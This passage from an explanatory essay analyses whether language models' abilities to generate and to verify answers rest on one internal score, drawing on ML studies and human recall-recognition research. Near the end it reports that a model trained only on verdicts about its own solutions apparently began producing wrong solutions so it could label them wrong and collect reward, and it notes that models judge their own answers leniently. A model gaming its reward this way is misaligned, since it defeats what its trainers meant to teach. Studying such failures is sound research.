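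But giving a verdict also places extra demands on a model. In another experiment, Hu and Frank compared asking a model which of two sentences is more grammatical with measuring which sentence the model gives the higher probability. Asking gave worse results. If extra demands can lower performance at either generating or verifying, they can explain a gap in either direction, so this explanation is as flexible as the one it replaces. Hu and Frank avoid this problem by predicting that the gap will shrink as models improve, and their results matched that prediction on the tasks they tried.

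### Agreement between answers and verdicts

Researchers can check whether a model's verdicts agree with its answers, instead of comparing two accuracies. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) opens with an example in which ChatGPT answers that 7 + 8 is 15 and then calls "7+8=15" false. The paper defines consistency as the share of cases in which a model's verdict matches what it was prompted to write.

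If a model judged only its best attempts, it could be perfectly consistent by approving every answer. Li and colleagues prevent this by having the model write deliberately wrong answers too. For arithmetic, the model writes a correct answer and a wrong one, then has to call the first true and the second false. For trivia, it writes a correct answer and a misleading one, and later picks the correct one from the pair, shown in random order. Random guessing would score 50% in both designs.

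On average, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, GPT-3.5 79%, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 60%. GPT-4's rate was 95% for trivia and 76% for arithmetic. We would expect some difference like this under the single-score model, because a true-or-false verdict needs a threshold and picking the better of two answers doesn't. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

When a model's verdict disagrees with its own answer, the verdict isn't necessarily wrong. In one task, a model had to write about the benefits of the right to bear arms in the character of a gun control advocate, and then say which of two characters was more likely to have written the text. GPT-4 was consistent 52% of the time. If it ignored the character when it wrote the text, an accurate verdict would count as inconsistent.

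Agreement also does not prove that an answer is right, since a model can give a wrong answer and then approve it. Even so, when Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B without labelled data, using only cases where its answers and verdicts agreed, its consistency rose to about 94% and its answers and verdicts became more accurate. Answers that pass two imperfect tests are more likely to be right, even if the tests partly overlap.

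RankAlign, whose correlations for Gemma-2-2B appeared in the first section, makes a finer comparison. Rodriguez and colleagues calculate two quantities for each candidate answer:

generator log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

validator log-odds = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

Here p is the probability that the model begins its answer with the candidate's first token, and P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that it replies "yes" or "no" when asked whether the candidate is right. The correlation between these quantities tests the single-score model more directly than a difference in accuracy does. As the first section showed, one score can produce almost any difference in accuracy, depending on the number of rivals and where the threshold is set. Neither affects whether the two tasks rank candidates in the same order. For example, subtracting 2 from every validator log-odds cuts a 50% chance of "yes" to 12%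 but leaves the correlation unchanged.

Even if both tasks depend on a single score, the correlation might not be exactly 1, because the two log-odds could rise with the score at different rates.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained Gemma to make its verdicts agree with its answers. For each pair of candidate answers, they trained it to say "yes" more readily to the one it had been more likely to generate. The table shows the correlation among correct answers only, because two of the datasets contain no wrong ones. The last two columns show how well the model's ranking of possible answers identifies correct ones, where an answer counts as accepted if its first token is among the 100 most likely.

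| Task | Correlation before | After | Generator accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories ("a poodle is a kind of…") | 0.55 | 0.88 | 84% | 84% |
| Synonyms in context | 0.33 | 0.68 | 78% | 51% |
| Last word of a passage | 0.06 | 0.60 | 99% | 95% |
| Trivia | 0.19 | 0.57 | 89% | 45% |

The values of 0.06 and 0.19 pool different questions, as do the correlations in the first section, so they don't rule out the single-score model, though they appear to. A decisive test would compare several candidate answers to the same question.

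For categories, training the verdicts to follow the generator's ranking raised the correlation across all candidates from 0.76 to 0.94 but lowered the AUC of the verdicts from 0.97 to 0.935. The verdicts became slightly worse at telling true from false, so they had apparently contained some information that the ranking lacked. The training targeted only the replies to yes/no questions, so the damage to trivia answers suggests that generating and verifying share machinery. However, the Llama models that Rodriguez and colleagues trained showed little such damage.

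### Listing, judging and writing a rule

The number of competing answers complicates most comparisons between generating and verifying. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by showing models the same 15 words in both tasks. In the generating task, the model listed every word that satisfied a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. In the verifying task, it judged the words one at a time. In a third task, it wrote the rule as a short computer program, which the researchers ran on the words. Scores are F1, which penalises both wrong inclusions and omissions and has a maximum of 1.

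| Model | Lists the words | Judges each word | Writes a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 0.26 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.77 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.67 | 0.93 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 | not tested |

The gap between listing and judging is much too large for a strict single-score model, because comparing the same 15 scores with the same threshold should give the same set of words. The gap was 0.34 for the smallest Qwen model, 0.25 for the next and 0.29 for the two largest, so it also didn't shrink steadily with size, as Hu and Frank's account suggests it should.

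Chen and colleagues also had models fill in a form with a yes or no for each of the 15 words. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 this way, up from 0.40 for a free list but well below the 0.76 it scored when judging each word separately. Filling in the form is also verifying, so the remaining gap is between giving 15 verdicts in one reply and giving them in 15 separate runs. Reasoning lets a model consider the words in turn, and it removed the gap for GPT-5.1.

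The programs reverse the usual order. The smallest model could write an almost perfect checker for words that it judged poorly itself. The prompt states the rule, so the model only has to translate it into code, and the computer does the checking.

Writing tests for a program is harder than judging it directly, because the tests have to specify what a correct program would return. The 72-billion model judged programs with an F1 score of 0.90, but the tests it wrote accepted only 42% of the correct programs. Many tests contained wrong expected results. When Chen and colleagues replaced those from the 14-billion model with the output of a correct program, the share of usable test suites rose from 21% to 69%, and these still rejected about 95% of wrong programs. The model had chosen good inputs but computed the wrong outputs, so its weakness in writing tests was in generating the answers.

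Reasoning didn't consistently help here. It narrowed Claude Opus 4.8's gap between judging programs and writing tests from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't narrow GPT-5.1's.

Models reviewing a finished list were also better at spotting a word that didn't belong than at noticing one that was missing. After allowing for false alarms, they caught about 30% of the planted additions and 9% of the planted omissions. To notice an omission, a model has to come up with the missing word, so this kind of checking also involves generating.

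### Predicting the sign of the gap

Researchers can't use the description of a model as a generator plus a verifier to predict whether it will be better at generating or verifying answers on a new task. Either part could be the stronger one, so the description fits any result. GPT 5.4 was better at verifying basketball scores than at recalling them, GPT-4 was worse at grading trivia answers than at answering the questions, and a small Qwen model was worse at judging words than at writing a program to judge them.

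The details of the task are more useful for prediction. Generating is harder when the right answer has many plausible alternatives, and well-chosen wrong answers make verifying harder. It also matters whether the model has to make many decisions in one reply, and whether the scoring accepts any reasonable answer or only one.

When Nie and colleagues had models judge answers to exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially generous towards its own. The single-score model predicts such a preference, since a model tends to produce what it scores highly. One might expect a separate verifier to be at least as strict with the model's own answers as with others'. It could share the generator's preferences because both learned from the same text, but the two-part description doesn't require this.

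The description does suggest one risky prediction. If a model judges candidates much better than it lists them, having it propose many candidates and keep only those it approves should close the gap. Chen and colleagues registered this prediction in advance, and it failed. The filtered sets scored between 0.13 and 0.21, no better than the sets that models wrote in one attempt.

That doesn't rule out a separate verifier, because filtering can fail when good candidates are rare. If only one proposed word in 20 belongs, and a verifier accepts 80% of the right words and 20% of the wrong ones, only 17% of the words it accepts will belong. In mathematics, where a larger share of samples is correct, this kind of filtering often helps. The share of correct candidates and the verifier's error rates are enough to predict both outcomes, whether or not a separate part of the model does the verifying.

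## Recall and recognition in people and in models

Around 1970 several memory researchers, including Walter Kintsch, John Anderson and Gordon Bower, developed a theory of recall with a generator and a verifier. Someone recalling a list of words first searches memory for likely candidates, then decides which were on the list by how familiar each one seems. In a recognition test the experimenter supplies the candidates, so only the second step remains. The entry *generate-recognize theory* in Loterre, an online collection of scientific vocabularies, gives "dual-process theory" as a synonym, but the two steps don't correspond to Type 1 and Type 2 thinking.

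The main rival to the two-step account was strength theory, the human counterpart of the single-score model. It holds that a word has one strength in memory, and that recalling the word takes more strength than recognising it. This does not easily explain why people recall common words better than rare ones but recognise rare words better. The two-step account can explain it easily, because common words come to mind more readily while rare words are easier to place on a particular list.

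Barbara Tversky's *Encoding processes in recognition and recall* describes a similar result. People more easily retrieved words that had appeared on more of several overlapping lists, but were worse at recognising which lists those words had been on. This is weaker evidence against a single memory strength, because remembering a word and remembering where it appeared are different tasks.

Generate-recognize theory makes a strong prediction. If G is the chance that a word comes up as a candidate, and R is the chance that the person recognises it once it has, then

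chance of recall = G × R

G can't exceed 1, so people should never recall more of a list than they can recognise. Strength theory also predicts this, because a word must be stronger to be recalled than to be recognised.

### Words that people recalled but didn't recognise

Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson tested this prediction in 1973 with a procedure in four steps.

1. People studied pairs of weakly related words, such as "glue" and "chair", in order to remember the second word.
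2. They saw a word strongly related to the second one, such as "table", and wrote down the words it brought to mind. These often included "chair".
3. They went through the words they had written and marked any that they recognised from the list.
4. They saw "glue" again and tried to recall the word that went with it.

In the third step, people recognised only about a quarter of the list words they had written down. In the fourth, they recalled about 60% of the list. Many had therefore looked at "chair", failed to recognise it, and recalled it a few minutes later.

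Tulving had reported a milder form of the effect in 1968, in *When is recall higher than recognition?* Sixteen students learned 48 pairs and failed to recognise about 10% of the words they had learned, even with unlimited time. He attributed this to the cues available in each test. Thomson and Tulving argued in 1970 that a cue works only to the extent that it matches how a person took in the word when studying it. "Table" is ordinarily a good reminder of "chair", but it may be useless to somebody who studied "chair" with "glue".

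The experiment refutes any theory in which a word has one strength whatever the context, but not the single-score model, in which a score belongs to a question and an answer together. "Chair" could score highly as the partner of "glue" and poorly when the person has just been thinking about tables. But if the score can change with the cue, the single-score model makes predictions about recall and recognition only when both tests use the same cue. The same difficulty arises with language models, because a prompt for generating an answer can't have exactly the same wording as one that includes a proposed answer.

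Defenders of generate-recognize theory replied that people might have been judging a different meaning of the word from the one they had studied. Someone who studies "general" with a military word in mind may not recognise it next to "specific", where it has another meaning. If memory stores meanings, the recognition step is working properly but is given the wrong meaning to check. The effect should then disappear for words with only one meaning, and it nearly does. With names like Kierkegaard, which bring one person to mind, people failed to recognise only 1.4% of the names they could recall.

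Another early objection was that the effect might come from word pairs whose association is stronger in one direction. Olson (1975) discusses this possibility in *Encoding Specificity*, a dissertation on whether the effect is an artefact. For example, "glue" might bring "chair" to mind more strongly than "chair" brings "glue" to mind. A person who needs to remember the pair to recognise "chair" would then fail, even though "glue" works well as a cue.

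Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021), in *Recallable but not recognizable*, looked for such failures at the moment of recall. Students studied 24 single words, then typed 48 words, including as many of the studied ones as they could, and labelled each "old" or "new". One group had no cues. The other saw cue words, half of which were strongly related to words on the list. The group with cues labelled 22% of the studied words they produced as "new", compared with 7% in the group without cues.

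Cues this strong bring their targets to mind more than half the time even when nobody has studied anything, so some of these words were probably free associations. Generate-recognize theory can explain that, because it allows people to generate words that they then fail to recognise. A second experiment is harder to explain. Ozubko and colleagues dropped the labelling and let people skip a cue or stop when they had finished, and people still produced about as many studied words. If people check every candidate, as the theory assumes, they should have left out the ones they didn't recognise. But this compares separate groups of about 30 students, and the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the number stayed the same.

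### Revised versions of the theory

Larry Jacoby and Ann Hollingshead proposed in 1990 that people check only some of the candidates they generate during recall. Guynn and McDaniel (1999), in *Generate-Sometimes Recognize, Sometimes Not*, found that this proposal doesn't fully explain recall. People produced more rare words when they tried to recall a list than when they generated words without checking them. Checking can only remove candidates, so recall must sometimes involve another process. Guynn and McDaniel suggest that people can use what they stored during study to reach the right word directly.

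Brainerd, Reyna and Howe (2009) combine the two ideas in a theory where people recall a word either by retrieving it directly or by reconstructing a candidate and then judging whether it is familiar.

Other experiments do separate generation from recognition. The reasoning behind them, described by McDaniel and Bugg (2008), is that thinking about how the words on a list relate to one another gives a person a structure to search, while attending to each word individually helps the person tell list words from others. Guynn, McDaniel and colleagues (2014), in *Relational and item-specific influences on generate-recognize processes in recall*, gave some people anagrams of the words to solve, which directs attention to individual words. This improved recognition but did not significantly improve generation, while sorting the words into categories did. Hunt, Smith and Toth (2016), in *Category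 cued recall evokes a generate-recognize retrieval process*, likewise found that attending to what was distinctive about each word affected recognition.

These results are the strongest evidence in memory research for a separate generator and verifier. A single memory strength can't easily explain them, because a task that strengthens the studied words should help both steps. They fall slightly short of a double dissociation, since a benefit that isn't statistically significant may still exist. They also come from recall with cues such as category names, where searching through candidates is an obvious strategy.

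Recall and recognition also differ in ways that don't fit neatly into two steps. Answering part of a memory test makes the rest harder, and Wilson, Kellen and Criss (2021) note that this interference seems to depend on the words a person retrieves in free recall, but on the words the experimenter presents in recognition. Cox and colleagues (2018), in *Information and Processes Underlying Semantic and Episodic Memory*, compared a wide range of memory tasks and found processes that probably relate to using context as a cue and to producing a response. Producing a response is part of recall, but it neither finds candidates nor checks them.

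### One process or two in recognition

Psychologists also disagree about whether recognition itself is a single process. Andrew Yonelinas and others distinguish recollection, which brings back details of the original event, from familiarity, the bare feeling of having met something before. In Yonelinas's model, recollection either succeeds or fails. If it succeeds on a share r of the studied words, and familiarity decides the rest, then

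chance of accepting a studied word = r + (1 − r) × Φ(d′/2 − c)

where the last factor is the usual signal detection formula for a single score. John Wixted argues that people combine recollection and familiarity into one graded strength, which varies more among studied words than among new ones. Both models explain why people are completely sure about many studied words and rarely that sure about new ones. Yonelinas attributes the certainty to recollection and Wixted to the words at the top of a wide range.

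Asking people which process they used hasn't settled the matter. In a common procedure, they report whether they "remember" a word or just "know" that it was on the list. *Amount, not strength of recollection, drives hippocampal activity* warns that "know" answers may involve recollection that people don't report, and that this recollection increases with confidence. Comparing the two kinds of answer can then amount to comparing strong memories with weak ones. John Dunn applied state-trace analysis to many such experiments in 2008 and found that a single dimension was enough to explain the results.

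Both of the proposed processes are ways of verifying, as in the belief-bias experiments, so even strong evidence for Yonelinas's account would tell us nothing about generating. Recognition tests can also involve generating. *Could masked conceptual primes increase recollection?* points out that when there are only a few possible answers, people can try each one. For example, someone asked whether a word appeared in red or green can imagine it in both colours and choose whichever seems familiar.

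### Teaching language models invented facts

Davidson and colleagues, who ran the basketball test, point to recall and recognition in people as a precedent for the factual gap in language models. They wanted to see how the gap develops during training. Because it is hard to tell how often a real fact appears in a model's training data, they invented 150 facts in six subjects, including medicine and politics. One invented fact is that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease.

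The researchers trained eight models, a smaller one (3 to 4 billion weights) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The training text stated each fact in ten different wordings and contained no questions. During training, they repeatedly asked each model to generate the answers and to judge proposed ones, and the model wrote some reasoning before doing either. There were three phases.

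1. In acquisition, the models trained on the statements until they could do both tasks or reached a limit. Every model learned to verify the facts before it could generate them. The gap usually closed with more training, but the smaller Phi-4 model kept one throughout.
2. In continual learning, models that had learned the facts trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Their ability to generate the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off well above that, especially in the larger models.
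3. In updating, models that had learned the facts trained on the same statements with new answers in place of the old ones. They switched to generating the new answers but went on accepting the old ones as well.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that verifying and generating should count as distinct capabilities, but a single score can produce all of these results. The table below illustrates this with made-up scores, where the model accepts anything that scores above 1.

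| Stage | Original answer | Strongest rival | Model generates | Model accepts the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in acquisition | 2 | 3 | the rival | yes |
| Late in acquisition | 4 | 3 | the original | yes |
| After unrelated training | 2 | 3 | the rival | yes |
| After an update | 2 | 3 (the new answer) | the new answer | yes, and the new one too |

Under the single-score model, there is reason to expect verification to come first. Suppose 50 wrong answers compete with the true one, and the threshold for accepting an answer rejects 90% of them. The language model can accept the true answer once it passes the threshold, but generates it only once it also outscores the five wrong answers that pass. By the same reasoning, if a fact slowly fades, the language model should stop generating it before it stops accepting it. A single score can therefore explain the dissociation in the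 second phase, where competing answers impair generation but not verification.

The length of the answers probably widens the gap. If a name like "Hoibalbali" takes five tokens and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it writes the whole name correctly 33% of the time.

Many of the false statements may also have been easy to reject. The examples in the paper's appendix pair an invented cure with a real disease, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. Davidson and colleagues chose real diseases because the right verdict on an invented cure for another invented disease is unclear. But a model could pass this test by accepting any statement that joins two invented names, without knowing which cure goes with which disease.

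One observation is harder to explain with the single-score model. During the unrelated training, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original statements, and generation declined along with prediction. Verification held up even as the predictions went on getting worse. If the verdicts were based on the probability of the statement alone, acceptance should have kept falling too. The probabilities of true and false statements may have fallen together, leaving the difference between them intact, but Davidson and colleagues tracked only the true statements.

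The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a model verifies an answer by recalling its own and comparing the two. Early in acquisition, models accepted answers that they couldn't yet produce. After an update, they could produce the new answer and had room to do so in their reasoning, but they still accepted the old one. On the mathematics problems that Zhou and colleagues studied, by contrast, verifiers often solved the problem first.

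However, accepting both answers isn't clearly a mistake. A typical training sentence reads "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", and a disease can have two cures, so nothing in the new text contradicted the old claim. A better test would use facts that allow only one answer, like a capital city or a date of birth.

The table also implies that a model that generates the rival in the first or third row, where the rival scores 3, should accept it when someone proposes it. A separate verifier could reject it. Davidson and colleagues could have tested this but didn't. Their paper defines a measure of how well a model judges its own answers, but its results are for statements that the researchers supplied.

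### Basketball scores, share prices and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested whether commercial models go through the same stages, using real events from 2002 to 2024. The events were, from most to least written about, closing values of the S&P 500 share index, final scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. For old or obscure events, models could neither generate nor verify the facts. For better-covered events they could verify but not generate them, and for the best-covered they could do both. Models reached this last stage earliest for the share index and never fully reached it for the lottery numbers.

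The three kinds of fact also differ in how many plausible answers they have and in how close the false versions were to the truth, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. The trend over the years is better evidence, because the number of possible results in a lottery draw stays about the same from year to year.

Davidson and colleagues use these stages to explain why Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia questions. They suggest that those models had seen the facts often enough for the gap to close. That seems unlikely, because the models answered fewer than half the questions correctly. It probably matters more that the models were judging their own wrong answers.

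A fourth set of questions asked models whether a song held a certain rank in a certain week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. When the false statement named a song that held the rank in a nearby week, the odds that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected it were around 40% lower than for a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs one week away. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the models that accepted both old and new answers, but chart facts don't go out of date, since each song did hold the rank in its own week. In Gemini, the effect was also about as strong for later weeks as for earlier ones, which looks like ordinary confusion between similar facts.

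More reasoning changed how the models judged statements but didn't help them generate facts more accurately. When the researchers raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it still generated 45% of the facts correctly, averaged over the share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Its acceptance of true statements rose from 82% to 90%, and its rejection of false ones fell from 64% to 61%. In the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, acceptance of true statements rose from 71% to 91% and rejection of false ones fell from 54% to 43%. Most of this change is a lower threshold for accepting statements, which the single-score model allows.

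Reasoning can also bring in evidence unrelated to the fact itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro once accepted a statement about a 2002 lottery draw after reasoning that statements in prompts like this one usually match the records. That reasoning can't help the model when it has to produce the numbers itself.

### How a correction for chance can reverse the gap

Guessing a basketball score correctly is nearly impossible, but guessing whether a stated score is correct works half the time when true and false statements are equally common. There are at least three ways to compare GPT 5.4's 50% for generating basketball scores with its 84% for verifying them.

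- The raw gap is 34 points in favour of verifying.
- Davidson and colleagues' correction subtracts the 50% that a constant verdict would achieve. That leaves 34% for verifying, which is 16 points less than generating.
- Rescaling divides the corrected figure by the most it could be, (0.84 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.68. Verifying is now 18 points ahead.

Subtracting chance shows whether a verifier is useful, but it distorts comparisons between verifying and generating. A perfect verifier scores only 50% after the subtraction, so it would seem worse than a model that generates 51% of the answers. Rescaling puts both tasks on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect score.

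The choice matters for one of the paper's conclusions, that distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) widens the gap. The table gives the paper's averages over the three kinds of fact at low reasoning effort, along with the corrected gaps calculated from those averages.

| Model | Generates | Verifies | Raw gap | Chance subtracted | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | +28 | −22 | +1 |
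| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | +33 | −17 | −4 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | +39 | −11 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | +18 | −32 | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | +20 | −30 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | +31 | −19 | −2 |

The raw gap grows as the models get smaller. It is largest for GPT 5.4 nano, whose verdicts were right less than half the time. Nano refused most questions about the less-covered events but never refused to give a verdict, so part of its gap reflects a policy about when to answer. After rescaling, the other five models have almost no gap, and it no longer grows as the models get smaller.

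Rescaling assumes that the model can identify the right verdict on 68% of the basketball statements and guesses on the rest. With a graded score there is no such division, and the expected gap between the two abilities depends on the number of plausible answers. Saying which ability is better therefore requires some theory of how the errors arise.

The verdicts are useful whichever scale one prefers. Suppose two people disagree about a score from 2013 and one of them is right. If GPT 5.4 judges each claim separately, and the two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right claim in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases and only the wrong claim in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%. In the remaining cases, it accepts both or neither.

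### Facts that a model has stored but doesn't recall

People know more than they can recall at any one moment. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which Tulving had people study a list of words and try to recall it three times in a row. They recalled only about half of the words all three times, and sometimes recalled words they had missed earlier. Psychologists call such memories available but not always accessible.

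*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) applied the distinction to 13 language models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. It counted a fact as encoded, or stored, if the model could supply the missing part after reading the original article up to that point, and as known if the model could answer questions about it without that text. The questions ran in both directions, from band to club and from club to band.

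The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning switched on, they still couldn't recall 11–12%. Model size mainly affected how many facts were encoded. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

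However, the definitions exaggerate the contrast. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four questions. Suppose a model passes each test or question 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the original context gives no help. It would pass at least one of the two tests 99% of the time, but all four questions only 66% of the time.

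The same problem affects the comparison between famous and obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited articles and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded famous facts and 63.3% of the encoded obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that obscure facts are mostly stored but hard to reach. But if the tests were independent, and a model passed each one 95% of the time for famous facts and 85% of the time for obscure ones, the encoding figures would be almost equal (nearly 100% and 98%) and the recall figures very different (81% and 52%). Real tests of the same fact aren't independent, so this can't explain the whole pattern, though it may explain a good part of it.

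Questions that reverse the order of the original text provide firmer evidence, because the same standard applies in both directions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when it reversed that order. Earlier researchers had named this weakness the reversal curse and often took it to mean that models store an association in only one direction. But when Calderon and colleagues used multiple-choice versions, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions. The models had evidently stored something that connects the club to the band. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference.

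This resembles the objection about lopsided word pairs in human memory, where "glue" may bring "chair" to mind more readily than the reverse, and it doesn't require a separate verifier. The right band has to outscore only three others in the multiple-choice version, but every band the model has seen in training in the open version. The wrong options also differ between the two directions, which may be why the reversed questions were easier.

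By writing out their reasoning, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they hadn't encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 20 points on obscure facts and 11 on famous ones, and GPT-5 by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, when thinking of related things can bring it back. The facts they tested need no chain of inference, so they argue that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. Reasoning also made the answers more consistent, which counts against the explanation that it helps only by varying the answers and so giving the model more chances to be right.

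Davidson and colleagues found that extra reasoning did not improve recall, but they compared low effort with medium effort, while Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. The two studies also tested different kinds of facts. Someone trying to remember where Oasis first played can think about Manchester, the band's early years and the clubs of the time, and any of these might serve as a cue. Someone trying to remember the final score of a particular basketball game has far fewer cues to think about.

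## Training a model to solve or to check

If generating and verifying use the same internal score, training that makes the score more accurate should improve both abilities, whichever one the training rewards. If they depend on separate mechanisms, training could improve one without the other. Researchers can test this by training copies of the same model in different ways.

Neither result would be decisive. Training a model to verify could improve its answers simply because both tasks need arithmetic and careful reading. Training it to solve problems can leave its verdicts unchanged even under the single-score model, because the training might only make it give its highest-scoring answer more consistently. It would then solve more problems if those answers were usually right, but its scores would rank answers in the same order as before, so its verdicts needn't improve.

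### Rewarding answers or verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared the two kinds of training on three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and a reward makes the successful ones more likely in future. One copy of each model learned to solve mathematics problems:

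1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. A program rewards the solutions whose final answer matches the answer key.
3. Training makes each solution more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average of the eight, divided by their standard deviation.

If two of the eight solutions are right, and the reward is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

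Another copy learned to verify. It received a problem and one of its own solutions, wrote some reasoning, and gave a verdict. The program rewarded it for correct verdicts, never for solving problems. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps on the same set of problems.

When most solutions are wrong, a model rewarded for correct verdicts can collect most of the reward by rejecting everything. Chen and colleagues therefore showed the model equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and left out problems on which all its solutions were wrong. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse problem with training a model only on verdicts about its latest solutions. The model apparently began writing wrong solutions, which is easy, and then labelled them all wrong. Verdict-only training worked much better on a fixed set of solutions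 collected beforehand.

### From checking to solving

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy and the average length of a solution in tokens.

| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to verify | Length, trained to solve | Length, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
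| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained only to verify solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues think these models recognise errors better and so do fewer pointless checks. But the comparison doesn't include the models before this training, so the difference in length may exist only because training to solve made solutions longer.

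The missing baseline matters even more for accuracy, because two kinds of training can also reach the same accuracy if neither improves it much. Chen and colleagues give one comparison with an untrained model, using the most common of many sampled answers. On four of the tests, the smallest model averaged 23.1% before training, 23.4% after practice at solving and 25.1% after practice at verifying. Scoring only the most common answer hides any gain from giving that answer more often, so practice at solving probably improved single attempts by more than 0.3 points. Still, the gain from practice at solving looks easy to match.

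Yang and colleagues included the baseline and got a different result. They trained the same three sizes of Qwen2.5, in versions not yet tuned to follow instructions, and two other models that had been. The training began with about 1,300 critiques from GPT-5 for every model. The table shows average accuracy at solving problems.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Trained to verify | Trained to solve | Trained on both |
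|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 7.1% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 13.3% | 21.7% | 40.4% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 41.6% | 48.3% | 56.7% | 59.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 14.3% | 20.1% | 37.9% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38.3% | 43.4% | 53.8% | 56.0% |

Practice at verifying improved solving in every model, but only 25–44% as much as practice at solving did. The raw Qwen models had a lot to learn about presenting an answer, which may have favoured solving practice. That can't be the whole explanation, because verifying practice also helped less in Mistral and Llama, which already followed instructions. So there is good evidence that practice at verifying improves solving, but not for Chen and colleagues' finding that it helps as much as practice at solving.

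### From solving to checking

Chen and colleagues also claim that the transfer goes only one way, and that learning to solve doesn't make a model better at verifying. Their main evidence is the smallest model, whose verdicts on its own solutions didn't improve as it learned to solve. But they also had all three sizes judge solutions written by another model, and those results don't support such a general claim:

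| Model | Right verdicts, untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 45.58% | 45.95% (+0.37) | 62.31% (+16.73) |
| 3 billion | 59.82% | 55.19% (−4.63) | 65.69% (+5.87) |
| 7 billion | 64.46% | 68.84% (+4.38) | 69.50% (+5.04) |

In the largest model, training to solve gave 87% of the improvement that training to verify did, and the two copies finished less than a point apart. The asymmetry therefore holds for the two smaller models but almost vanishes in the largest. A model may have to reach a certain level before training to solve improves its verification, but three models from one family are too few to establish a trend. The largest model might still be poor at judging its own solutions, which is a different task.

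Even the large gain in the smallest model is hard to interpret. For any mix of right and wrong solutions, either accepting them all or rejecting them all gives at least 50% accuracy. The untrained model scored below 50%, so some of its 17-point gain may have come from a better threshold for accepting solutions or from learning to state a verdict properly.

The same problem affects the most dramatic evidence for the asymmetry. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model trained to solve problems judged its own solutions correctly 26.8% of the time. When training also rewarded correct verdicts, the figure was 74.5%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a model of the same size trained to solve problems got about 24% of the problems right on the same five tests. A model with that accuracy would score about 24% as a verifier if it approved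 every solution and about 76% if it rejected every one. Changing the threshold for approving a solution could therefore produce nearly the whole difference, which is consistent with the single-score model.

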